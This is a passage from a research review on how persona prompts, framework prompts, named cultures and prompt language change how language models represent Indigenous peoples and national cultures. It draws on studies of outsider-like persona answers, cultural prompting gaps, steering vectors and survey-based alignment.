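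All three answers also mention colonisation and sovereignty, and two name self-determination. Bennett and colleagues found these subjects missing from the answer about life's purpose. A different version of the model may explain some of the difference, but the question probably explains more. Definitions of Indigenous peoples usually refer to colonisers, as the one by Lewis and colleagues does, while general writing about the purpose of life usually does not. ChatGPT can evidently write about sovereignty, but the word "Indigenise" did not prompt it to do so in the answer about life's purpose.

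The three answers are very similar. Each centres on ancestral ties to land, and two contrast land as a resource with land as something living. One describes Indigenous peoples as diverse and forming many nations, but its speaker belongs to none of them. Under the Yolŋu rule that people may tell only their own story, such a speaker has no story it may tell. A picture can also falsely present an Indigenous person. *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) includes an example, an AI-made "Elder" used as a provocation for research participants.

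### Do personas resemble members or outsiders?

The studies above do not show whether a persona's answer is closer to what members of a group say or to what outsiders imagine they would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *Large language models that replace human participants*. Their 16 identities covered race, gender, the two combined, age and disability in the United States. None was Indigenous, so the evidence is indirect.

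For each identity, the team recruited 100 people who held it and 100 who did not, 3,200 in all. Members answered as themselves, and outsiders imitated a member. The team also told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of such a person living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question. One question was what it is like to be that person in American society today. Others called for political opinions or narrow judgments, such as whether a message was offensive.

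To compare the texts, the researchers first removed giveaway words such as "woman". A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each model answer *m*, they found the distance to the nearest answer by a member and to the nearest answer by an outsider:

*d*(in) = min distance(*m*, member's answer)  *d*(out) = min distance(*m*, outsider's answer)

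If *d*(out) is smaller on average, the persona sounds more like an imitation. The team repeated the comparison with five other measures, including shared words and positions on a five-point scale. Using six measures on four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity and question.

When asked what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the political questions, they were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision, 27 for a member of Generation Z and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person. The narrow tasks showed no such effect. In one political answer, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, attributed its view of immigration to being unable to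 see images of crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of how blindness affects opinions.

Wang and colleagues trace the pattern to the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write, so a passage that names a group may well come from someone outside it. This explanation implies the same problem for any group that outsiders often write about, including Indigenous peoples. However, the effect was not universal. The researchers do not single out Black or Asian personas, and in many cases members and outsiders did not differ significantly, which makes "closer to outsiders" a weak finding there. We should not assume the result holds for the Mi'kmaq or the Yolŋu without asking them. That would be difficult with this design, because the team could study only groups from which a recruitment website could supply enough participants.

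The evidence for flattening is stronger. On nearly every measure, for almost every identity and model, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's own members. In a hundred answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, as though everyone shared it, while one non-binary person explained that he uses both "he" and "they". The measured lack of variety parallels the homogenising that McMaster and colleagues describe.

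Simple remedies did little. When the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, GPT-4 produced nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. In a small check with one identity and one question, reminding the models that identity is only part of a person made little difference for most of them.

Replacing the label "a Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. The substitution was less reliable for White men and women. For an Indigenous persona, it also has the drawback that an invented name makes an invented speaker more convincing.

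All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will share these limits as long as developers train them on online text to produce the most likely words, but they make no claim about other kinds of training. Their prediction still has to be tested on current models.

### What an insider can catch

The direct studies are limited because they use few prompts and older models, and their findings depend on interpretation. The readers also knew that a machine had written the text, so those who expected stereotypes may have found them more easily. None of the studies mixed in answers by Indigenous people to test whether readers would judge those differently.

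However, an insider can notice things that no automatic score would detect. Charles Menzies, an anthropologist who has spent a lifetime on the water, asked the free version of ChatGPT for a short first-person account of growing up on a commercial fishing boat in Prince Rupert, British Columbia. His prompt had no Indigenous framing, so the example illustrates how inside knowledge helps a reader judge an answer, but it is not evidence about Indigenous personas. The essay mentioned the hum of the engine, but Menzies (2026) writes in *GenAI and a Writing Assignment* that "Fishboat engines don't hum, they shout." Much of the essay sounded to him like a tourist's trip on a boat. When he asked for a storm, ChatGPT wrote one that builds character, which he recognised as a tired trope.

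Menzies also thought the essay would easily pass as a short student assignment. A marker who had never worked on a boat would not have marked the humming engine as an error, and a program that compares meanings would probably not distinguish it from a roaring one. The Point's *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (2025) reports, from tests of two chatbots for teachers, that fluent writing hides this sort of error.

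Asking the model for its sources didn't settle where the essay came from. ChatGPT first replied that it had used only general knowledge and no external sources, then offered three articles, two of them by Menzies. All three exist and can help a reader learn more, but the model produced them after the essay, and nothing in the exchange establishes that the essay came from them. Menzies nevertheless concludes that he was the source. A user who asks an "Elder" persona for references could be misled in the same way, because real citations at the end of an invented account make it look as if it were based on them.

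A model's assessment of its own answers can't replace an insider's. *Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity* examined ChatGPT's "self-perceived bias" in scenes of Indigenous people in various roles. This may show which biases the model can describe, but a model that gets a detail wrong in its writing is unreliable for checking that detail.

Specific observations deserve more weight than general impressions. Another fisher could confirm what Menzies writes about the engine, whether or not they knew that a machine had written the essay. Anyone with the text can check whether the Indigenised answer mentions self-determination. The judgement that an answer is "superficial" is harder to check, and a sceptic could fairly ask how many human-written paragraphs of the same length would also be called superficial.

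### Persona prompts and framework prompts

Two constructed prompts about building near the Waitepuru stream illustrate the two kinds of framing. The persona prompt reads, "You are a Māori elder from the Bay of Plenty. Is it safe to build here?" The framework prompt reads, "Use whakapapa and pūrākau, as Daniel Hikuroa explains them, to work out what matters for building here. Do not speak as a Māori person."

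No study has compared asking a model to speak as an Indigenous person with asking it to answer from an Indigenous knowledge system. The published attempts include no clear example of the second kind of prompt. *AI, Reconciliation, and Settler Teachers’ Mediated Morality* (Groten, Adams and Kowalchuk) describes a teacher who asks ChatGPT for Cree star stories. The closest example is a conversation in Andreotti's *Entangled (“whole shebang”) Relationality in AI Kin-Machine Engagement* with a ChatGPT named Aiden that calls itself a "kin-machine", a participant in the web of life.

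| Source | Request to the model | People named | Speak as a member? | Reason with that people's concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | Indigenise an existing answer | None | No | No |
| McMaster and colleagues | Adopt an Australian First Nations persona | No single people | Yes | No |
| McMaster University | Define Indigenous peoples as an Indigenous person | None | Yes | No |
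| Tekobbe | Write a story about a Choctaw child | Choctaw | No | No |
| Groten and colleagues | Supply Cree star stories | Cree | No | No |
| Andreotti | Converse as a "kin-machine" | None | No | Relational ideas, tied to no one people |

Two of these cases show that dropping the persona solves only part of the problem. Cree star stories carry science, values, morals and history, so a model that supplies one without claiming to be Cree is still reproducing a story that belongs to the Cree. Andreotti's Aiden does not claim to be Indigenous, but it is still a character with a name and a first-person voice.

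The closest thing to a side-by-side test of personas and frameworks compares only personas. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) varied how the prompt assigned the role and how it described the group, and both choices significantly affected the results. The models often stereotyped marginalised groups, especially non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Words such as "vibrant" and "proud" distinguished the Hispanic woman persona, and only Hispanic personas made the models switch language. If wording matters this much among personas, asking for a persona instead of a framework could well change the answer too, but the study doesn't show in which direction.

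A persona does not reliably add knowledge either. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, the choice of persona changed the strongest models' accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. The small model Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points, with the largest gain when it was told to be a professor. AfriqueQwen 14B, which had Africa-specific training, did worse with personas. The study attributes Llama's gain to the role nudging the model to answer more carefully, not to any lived knowledge of Igbo culture.

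A persona may change how a model treats evidence as well as its style, which is a reason for caution. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), in its review of earlier research, cites a study in which personas led models into motivated reasoning. If a model speaking as a Māori elder dismissed the flood map because its training text links elders with distrust of officials, its reasoning would have changed because of a stereotype.

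Persona prompts are short, and the user needs no prior knowledge of the people's concepts. They are also good for exposing a model's stereotypes, which is how McMaster and colleagues used them. But a framework prompt requires the user to know which concepts to name and where to find a recognised account of them. The model can still misuse the concepts, and a user who takes one out of its system may end up inserting a piece of Indigenous knowledge into a Western answer, which two-eyed seeing rules out.

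For most questions, a framework prompt is a better choice than a persona prompt. It does not require a false statement about who is speaking, and a reader can check each step of the answer against the account named in the prompt. For example, a reader can check the claim that a pūrākau records where a channel has moved against Hikuroa's briefing, but cannot check a persona's claim to remember the stream from childhood. Whether framework prompts also produce better answers is unknown. Readers from the named community who do not know which prompt produced which answer are best placed to judge.

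## Choose what to put in the prompt: a people's name, details, a language

Someone writing a framework prompt can name only the people, add details such as a place or a concept, write in the people's own language, or combine these. Nobody has compared these options for an Indigenous people. The available studies concern national cultures and three Indian storytelling traditions, so their evidence is indirect.

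### Stating the culture outright

When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. If the question mentions Japan, it answers "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, built a test of about 12,000 items to measure this kind of difference. Each question offers one local answer and one American answer. A question about the most common alcoholic drink "around here", for example, offers rakı and whiskey. Other questions ask the model to guess the user's name or city, or cover everyday customs. Seven models answered each question in four versions, which for Turkey look like this:

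| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | The question alone | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
| Turkish | The question alone, translated | Both parts, translated |

The team did the same for Russian, French and Bengali. People in Turkey mostly write in Turkish and seldom announce where they live, so the Turkish question without a country is closest to ordinary use. Adding the country is what researchers call cultural prompting. Veselovsky and colleagues measure how much it helps with the explicit–implicit gap:

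gap = P(local answer | English, country stated) − P(local answer | local language, no country stated)

The gap is how much more often the model gives the local answer when an English prompt states the country than when the prompt's language is the only clue to the country. It exceeded 10 percentage points for most models and languages, and reached 68 points for Bengali on Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. For example, the gap was 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 22 points for Gemma 2 27B.

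Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer for 56 per cent of the Turkish questions when the prompt didn't name the country, and for 91 per cent when it did. Guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent. The model could evidently tell the Turkish answer from the American one, but writing in Turkish did little to make it choose the Turkish answer.

Part of the gap, however, comes from the model having no reason to assume any particular place, rather than from American bias. Without a stated country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about the user's city and 32 per cent of those about the user's name. Declining is a sensible response to a user who hasn't said where they live, but the analysis counts it as a failure. American questions showed a gap too. Gemma 2 9B gave the American answer 60 per cent of the time when the question was in English with no country stated,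 and 90 per cent of the time when it followed "I live in the United States".

### Adding a telling detail

A user may not need to state the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues also put one word before the question, chosen at random from a local dish, currency, city and object. For Bangladesh these were biriyani, taka, Dhaka and rickshaw. The gap shrank sharply for every model and language. If the same holds for Indigenous peoples, a word such as *whakapapa* might have much of the effect of "answer from mātauranga Māori".

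The test makes this look easier than it is. One of the four words named a large city, which could reveal the answer to a question about where the user lives. The model also only had to pick the local answer from the options, whereas someone asking about the Waitepuru stream needs the model to produce it.

Newer models did less well when they had to produce the answer. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 a picture and a conversation, then asked for a measurement such as a temperature or a distance. If the user mentioned shopping at the French chain Fnac, for example, or gave a phone number in the French format, the model should give a temperature in Celsius. When asked to name the user's country, the best model in each family was right about 80 per cent of the time after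 one such clue and almost always after two, but it still often gave the measurement in the wrong units.

Stating the country in the prompt narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. Telling the model to work out the user's background before answering raised the scores further, and the larger models then chose the right units about as reliably as they identified the country. A framework prompt can use the same order by asking the model to set out what a people's account implies before it gives any advice. Choosing units is an easier task, though, because each country sets them by convention, and no convention settles what a pūrākau implies for a building plan.

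Adding details also can't make up for knowledge that the model lacks. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared questions that Korean users had asked about pictures with versions that spelled out what the user meant. It found that missing cultural knowledge accounted for 12.7 per cent of the errors on the original questions and 19.0 per cent of those that remained after the rewording. For example, when shown orange bags beside a rural road, which Korean drivers know as sandbags for winter snow, models suggested road safety markers or wasp traps.

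### What naming a culture costs

Naming a country also narrowed what the models wrote. Veselovsky and colleagues gave them 24 open requests, such as a short story about a boy and his kite or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 replies to each. They compared the replies to each request using the same kind of number lists as the persona study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. A score of 1 would mean the lists all pointed in exactly the same direction.

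| Model | Similarity, no country stated | Similarity, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The increase for GPT-4o is about the size of its margin of error, but the other increases are clear. Some of the added similarity is what the user asked for, since thirty stories set in Turkey will have more in common than thirty stories that could be set anywhere. So similarity alone can't show that the stories got worse.

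The team also had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts and pick the one that relied more on stereotypes. For Gemma 2 9B, texts written with the country stated scored between 0.125 and 0.403, depending on the language, while those written without it scored about 0.01 or less. But GPT-4o also rated the texts with a stated country as more faithful to the culture in all five languages. A text with no local content can hardly stereotype anyone, so naming the country seems to have added both accurate detail and clichés. No readers from the five countries checked these ratings, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with such readers.

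### How researchers switch the associations on

The improvement from a single word suggests that the models had already stored the local associations. To find out where, Veselovsky and colleagues looked inside Gemma 2 9B. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every word or fragment has its own list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

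1. The researchers give the model an English question, "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", and it answers 1, for George.
2. They give it the same question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B, and save the activation of the last fragment at one layer.
3. They run the English question again and replace its activation at that layer with the saved one.
4. They record the new answer and repeat the procedure for every layer.

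The different labels make it possible to tell what the replacement carried over. If the model still answers 1, the replacement made no difference. If it answers B, the replacement carried over the finished answer to the Russian question. If it answers 2, the model is still answering the English question, but as if "here" were Russia. The answer 2 became much more likely at layer 23 and dropped away at layer 30. The pattern was the same when the saved activation came from a prompt that stated the country, and it was stronger than when only the language hinted at the country.

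The team then built steering vectors, which add a cultural setting without mentioning it in the prompt. They averaged the activations from many prompts that began "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average from the same prompts without that sentence. The difference is the steering vector *v*. While the model answered a new question, they added a multiple of *v* to its activation *h* at one layer:

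*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Across the five cultures, steering raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 per cent to between 67 and 80 per cent, depending on how the team built the vector. Stating the country raised it to 100 per cent. Steering helped much less on questions about customs, with a rise from 75 to at most 78 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when the country was stated. A vector made only from questions about names worked about as well on the other topics, so it held something more general than a list of names.

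A vector that only pushed the model away from American answers would also do well on these questions, so the team ran a test with five options, one from each culture. Guessing would get 20 per cent right. The vector for Bangladesh still raised the share of correct answers from 42 to 72 per cent, but the French one raised it only from 23 to 31 per cent. Evidently, only some of the vectors carried much information about a specific culture.

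The sample texts show how imprecise a vector can be. When asked for a traditional dance with the Turkish vector, the model gave the dabke, which it itself placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, a dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and the Russian one produced a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. These are anecdotes, but a model that confuses Turkey with its neighbours could well confuse the Mi'kmaq with another First Nation that people have written more about.

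Later work suggests that steering is hard to do reliably. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, built vectors from the difference between languages, without stating where a user lives. The vectors improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 points in any region and lowered it in others. Veselovsky and colleagues had also found that vectors built from language differences were weaker. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant to knowledge systems, because its vectors contrast two responses to the same dilemma that express opposite values.

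Steering a model requires access to its activations, so nobody can do it from an ordinary chat window. For a user, these experiments are evidence that a default answer can leave out associations the model has stored, and that the right words can bring them out. They don't show that a model has stored a knowledge system. The tasks covered names, cities and multiple-choice facts in five languages, none of them Indigenous, and treated each country as one culture. A model that links Sergey with Russia has learned which words occur together. The tests didn't require it to weigh evidence by a people's rules or to know who may tell a story. *Location Not Found* (2026), a later test of whether models adapt their factual answers to the language of a question, also leaves out cultural values and the languages with the least online text.

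### Is a name better than a description?

*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared three ways of asking for a story from a particular tradition. The traditions were the epic of Pabuji, which priest-performers in rural Rajasthan sing in front of a painted scroll; Sangam poetry, a classical Tamil literature of love and war; and the village folk tales of Bengal. The first prompt only named the tradition. The second added detail, such as a Rajput hero's vow to protect cattle in the Marwar desert. The third repeated the first in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Claude Sonnet and Gemini each answered all nine prompts three times, giving 54 texts.

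To score the new texts, Rathore collected 11 passages of the Pabuji epic, 21 Sangam poems and 10 passages of Bengali tales, all in English translation. He again turned each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each tradition's passages, and measured how similar each new text was to the average for its own tradition and to the averages for the other two. For both models and all three traditions, the new texts were closer to their own tradition's average, by between 0.10 and 0.19, so naming the tradition had changed more than the title of the story.

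| Tradition | Named only | Details added | Regional language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic | 0.752 | 0.708 | 0.468 |
| Sangam poetry | 0.650 | 0.582 | 0.504 |
| Bengali folk tales | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.393 |

*Average similarity of the texts to passages from their own tradition, by type of prompt.*

The name alone scored higher than the detailed prompt for two of the three traditions. This is weak evidence for leaving out details, because each figure averages only six texts and Rathore ran no significance tests. The score also favours typical stories, since it measures closeness to the average of 11 passages. A prompt about one vow in one desert should produce a tale about a single episode, which can lie further from that average than a general summary of the epic does, even if it is truer to the episode. Rathore also points out that both English prompts for the epic used distinctive names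 that occur in the passages, so a high score may partly reflect a model repeating "Pabuji" and "Marwar".

He also found that the models' stories for different traditions resembled each other, with similarities between 0.52 and 0.66, and concluded that the models partly blend the traditions. He may be right, but he gives no matching figure for the authentic passages, so it is hard to say how similar stories from different traditions should be on this scale.

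The low scores for regional languages need the most caution because the measurement method alone could have produced them. The reference passages were in English, and the program that compared the texts was trained mainly on English and other languages with plenty of text. A Bengali story that followed the tradition perfectly could therefore score lower than a mediocre English one. Rathore acknowledges that this plausibly inflates the drop. Translating the English stories into Bengali and scoring them again would be a simple check. If their scores fell to about 0.39, the language of the text would explain the whole difference.

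The Rajasthani result is also limited because the prompt tested Hindi, a large neighbouring language, rather than the language of the epic. Rathore describes the epic's originals as Hindi and Marwari, but no version of the prompt tested Marwari by itself. It would be tempting to substitute a larger language in the same way for an Indigenous people whose language a model handles badly.

### Writing the prompt in another language

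Other studies found that a local language can help. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asked models to name people in various professions, such as singers. They told the model that it was a Chinese-speaking assistant, and wrote the request in either English or Chinese. Human annotators then looked up 105 of the Chinese names from each version to check whether they belonged to real people in that profession. The Chinese prompt produced 92 genuine names and the English prompt 77. When the prompt also gave a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, the figures rose to 97 in Chinese and 85 in English. In preliminary tests, changing the language without adding cultural details had not made the answers more varied.

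Rathore suggests that his result and this one differ because the tasks differ. A Chinese prompt can bring up a wide range of Chinese people, while a Hindi prompt may not bring up one little-documented epic. This is plausible, but we can't be sure the results disagree until the scoring problem is solved. Chinese also has far more online text than any Indigenous language in this report.

A model can know more in a local language and still answer worse in it, because it understands the language less well. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the two effects for about 80 models and 13 languages. They compared local-language and English scores on questions about the local culture, then did the same for questions that need no local knowledge. The second comparison measures how much the model loses through weaker command of the language, so subtracting it leaves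 what the language adds:

knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least online text in the study, the average was −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95, on a scale that adjusts for question difficulty. The positive result means that these languages gave better access to local knowledge, but the −0.27 means that a user would still, on average, have got better answers by asking in English. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less through language, and answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language.

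The design may overstate the benefit. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural ones from the local language into English. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, the knowledge gap would be positive even with no difference in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only translations that native speakers rated highly. All the questions were multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to a written answer about a stream.

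The matching language isn't always the best one either. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller models on whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given statement as a stereotype. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and country, a prompt in a language other than the country's main one scored better. If prompts worked mainly by giving access to local knowledge, the country's main language should usually have scored higher. The models also tended to label too many statements as stereotypes, so changing the language may have helped partly by making them say yes less often.

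Changing the language can alter an answer in ways the user didn't request. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, put 20 everyday requests for advice, with nothing cultural in them, to five models in six languages. Even after the answers were translated into English, another model could usually match them to the culture associated with their original language. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also of lower quality. To check that the judge wasn't simply marking down Hindi, the researchers translated some answers from English into Hindi and others from Hindi into English, and those first written in English still scored higher. Rathore's comparison lacks this kind of check. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that generating media in local languages also shifted models' output towards men, most of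 all in Hindi.

Naming the culture may work less well in a language other than English. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that naming the country in an English prompt brought models' answers to a values survey 18.7 per cent closer to those of people there, compared with only 4.9 per cent in a Chinese prompt.

Even writing the prompt is difficult in many Indigenous languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) needed the sentence "The following is a sentence in [Language]" in 101 languages. It could not produce the full sentence for 14 of them, including Akuntsu and Borôro, two Indigenous languages of Brazil, and instead used a shorter phrase naming the language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* found that prompting in Igbo, which has about 30 million speakers, mainly made the writing worse.

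For most users, it is sensible to start by writing the prompt in a language that they can read and the model handles well, leaving the people's own terms untranslated. "Pūrākau" is a stronger cue than "legend" and doesn't imply that the story is untrue. A speaker of te reo Māori, the Māori language, has good reason to ask in both te reo and English, because a recent model may give information in te reo that it leaves out in English. Someone who can't read te reo would have to translate the reply, and couldn't tell whether an error came from the original or the translation.

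### One people, one place and one concept

The following prompt for the house by the stream is invented and untested: "Use pūrākau that Māori of the Bay of Plenty tell about the Waitepuru stream to work out what matters for building on the flat land beside it. First set out what they record about the stream. Then say what follows for the house." It replaces the broad request to "answer from an Indigenous perspective".

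The people's name in the prompt should draw out associations that a plain question leaves unused, as the country's name did in the experiments. The prompt includes the place because a people's name can still lead to the wrong community, much as the Turkish vector led to a Levantine dance. Naming the place also suits knowledge that belongs to a locality, as Graham's remark about each clan having its own Dreaming implies. The concept specifies what kind of evidence the model should use, so that a sentence about respect for nature doesn't count as an answer. The prompt's last two sentences follow the order of the instruction that worked for Miao and colleagues.

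The prompt deliberately leaves out the lizard and its flicking tail. If the user had mentioned them, finding them in the answer would show only that the model had used the prompt. "Pabuji" in Rathore's scores has the same problem. A user who knows one good detail can leave it out and see whether the model supplies it. Pasting in a community's published account is a different approach.

A narrow request can also lead the model to invent a narrative, because its training data probably contains far less text about one stream than about Māori in general. Models given English prompts invented more than a quarter of the Chinese names that Wang, Pan and colleagues checked. The broad prompt carries less of this risk, but only because a statement such as "water is sacred to Indigenous peoples" is too vague to check. People who know the Waitepuru can correct a false claim about what a particular pūrākau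 records there.

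## How far the change reaches: survey answers, stories and exam questions

In studies of cultural prompting, naming a country often changes the number a model picks on a survey. In stories and exam questions, it readily changes the names, foods and landscapes, but much less often the plot or the knowledge a student needs to answer correctly. Almost all of these studies compare countries or regions, so they are indirect evidence about Indigenous knowledge systems. However, they cover thousands of answers, while the direct studies cover only a few.

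### Measuring the distance to a country's answers

The World Values Survey puts the same questions about religion, politics and family to large samples of people in many countries. Ten of its questions, on matters such as happiness, trust, national pride and signing petitions, place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival, meaning a concern with security, to self-expression. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe how to put a language model on the same map:

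1. They turn each person's ten answers into numbers and put them on a common scale, so that a question with ten options doesn't outweigh one with three.
2. They use a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, and combine the ten numbers into two coordinates.
3. They average the coordinates of the people surveyed in each country, weighting the answers so that the sample matches the population.
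4. They ask the model the same ten questions and convert its answers in the same way.

If the model lands at (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ) and the country at (*x*꜀, *y*꜀), the distance between them is

*d* = √((*x*ₘ − *x*꜀)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)²)

Suppose a country lies at (−1.0, −0.5) and the model's default answers lie at (1.4, 1.3). The coordinates differ by 2.4 and 1.8, so the distance is 3.0. If naming the country moves the model's answers to (0.2, 0.4), the distance falls to 1.5.

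The prompt tells the model to reply with a number and not to give reasons. This survey can therefore show only the model's conclusion, which is one of the five things a framing may change. It cannot show what the model treated as evidence.

### What happens when the prompt names a country

Tao and colleagues introduced this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT models. When the prompt named no country, the models answered much like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the later models' answers closer to those of its people in 71 to 81 per cent of cases, according to a summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Naming the country didn't help for the rest, and for some of them it made the answers worse.

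Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire. Its 24 questions yield six scores, such as individualism and long-term orientation. Each model took the survey 50 times with no country named, and 50 times for each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's.

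Over the six countries, naming the country reduced the total difference for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it fell from 1,037 to 792, about 24 per cent. For Llama 3.1 it rose by 27 per cent, and its answers moved away from the named country in five of six cases. Taken together, the eight models' answers moved closer to India, Japan, China and the United States, but slightly further from Iran and clearly further from France.

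A small change in the answers to one question can change these scores a lot. The individualism score, for example, is 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) plus a constant, where *m*₄ is the average answer to question 4. A one-point change in the average answer to any of these four questions moves the score by 35 points. Luther and Brown attribute most of the differences between their results to one or two questions per score.

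Eren and colleagues asked whether better wording would help. They compared a hand-written persona prompt, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country, with instructions proposed by a second model. A program tested these instructions against the real answers of some countries and kept the best. The team then measured the results on countries the program had not used. The table gives the average distance for their most successful method.

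| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model, and the optimised prompt beat the hand-written one for four of the five. But across all four versions of the method the team tried, the optimised prompts did better in only 8 of 20 comparisons. The versions that used a small model to propose the wording did worst. Eren and colleagues also warn that a shorter distance on the map doesn't necessarily mean culturally appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing.

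### Closer to the country, or only to the middle

An average distance can fall even if the model learns nothing about any particular country. Suppose two countries lie at −2 and 2 on one axis, and a model's default answers put it at 3. Its distances from the two countries are 5 and 1, which average 3. If naming either country moves the model to 0, both distances become 2 and the average falls by a third, even though the model gives the same answers for both countries.

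*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models with countries on six cultural scores and found that the models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. Its measure of alignment therefore also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from that model's global average.

When Luther and Brown prompted the eight models to answer as a French person, every model's answers were closer to those of the United States than to those of France. GPT-5's were 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. A user who saw only that the answers had changed might have taken them for French ones, so it is worth checking which country's answers they resemble.

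GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers between countries more than the other six models did, but neither was among the three closest to the real scores. Luther and Brown suggest that the two varied their answers too much. With an Indigenous framing, the same error would mean exaggerating how much a people differs from everyone else.

Czolgowski and Iyasele looked at groups within countries. They built 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, combining country, sex, age group and education. The question was how important God is in the persona's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and they ran it 100 times per persona on each of three small models. Google's Gemma 3 12B reportedly gave a 7 for almost every persona. That is close to the American average of 6.7, so comparing averages would make the model look accurate, even though 39 per cent of the Americans surveyed answered 10.

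The paper's figures don't quite fit that description. It scores a model by how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, divided by nine, the largest possible move. A model that always answered 7 would score about 0.47 for China, where the average answer is 2.8, but Gemma's reported score is 0.20. Gemma must have given lower answers for at least some of the Chinese personas. The result for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B is easier to accept, because that model answered 7 or 8 for most personas, including Chinese ones, and its score of 0.44 for China was the worst in the study.

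Training a model to match survey answers can make this sameness worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured how well six models matched the answers of individual people from 14 countries. They also measured diversity, which is how much the models' answers differed between personas from different countries. Real people scored 37.9 for diversity, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 with persona prompts alone. After further training on survey answers, all six models matched people better, but their diversity fell below 11, and in one case to 0.5.

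The two results are compatible because always giving the majority's answer is a good way to match individuals. If 60 per cent of a group answer A and 40 per cent answer B, a model that always says A matches 60 per cent of them. A model that says A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, as the group does, matches only 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²). Prompting alone doesn't cause this loss because it doesn't retrain the model, but a developer who advertises a model as "culturally aligned" may have caused it already.

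### Would other words have moved the answers too?

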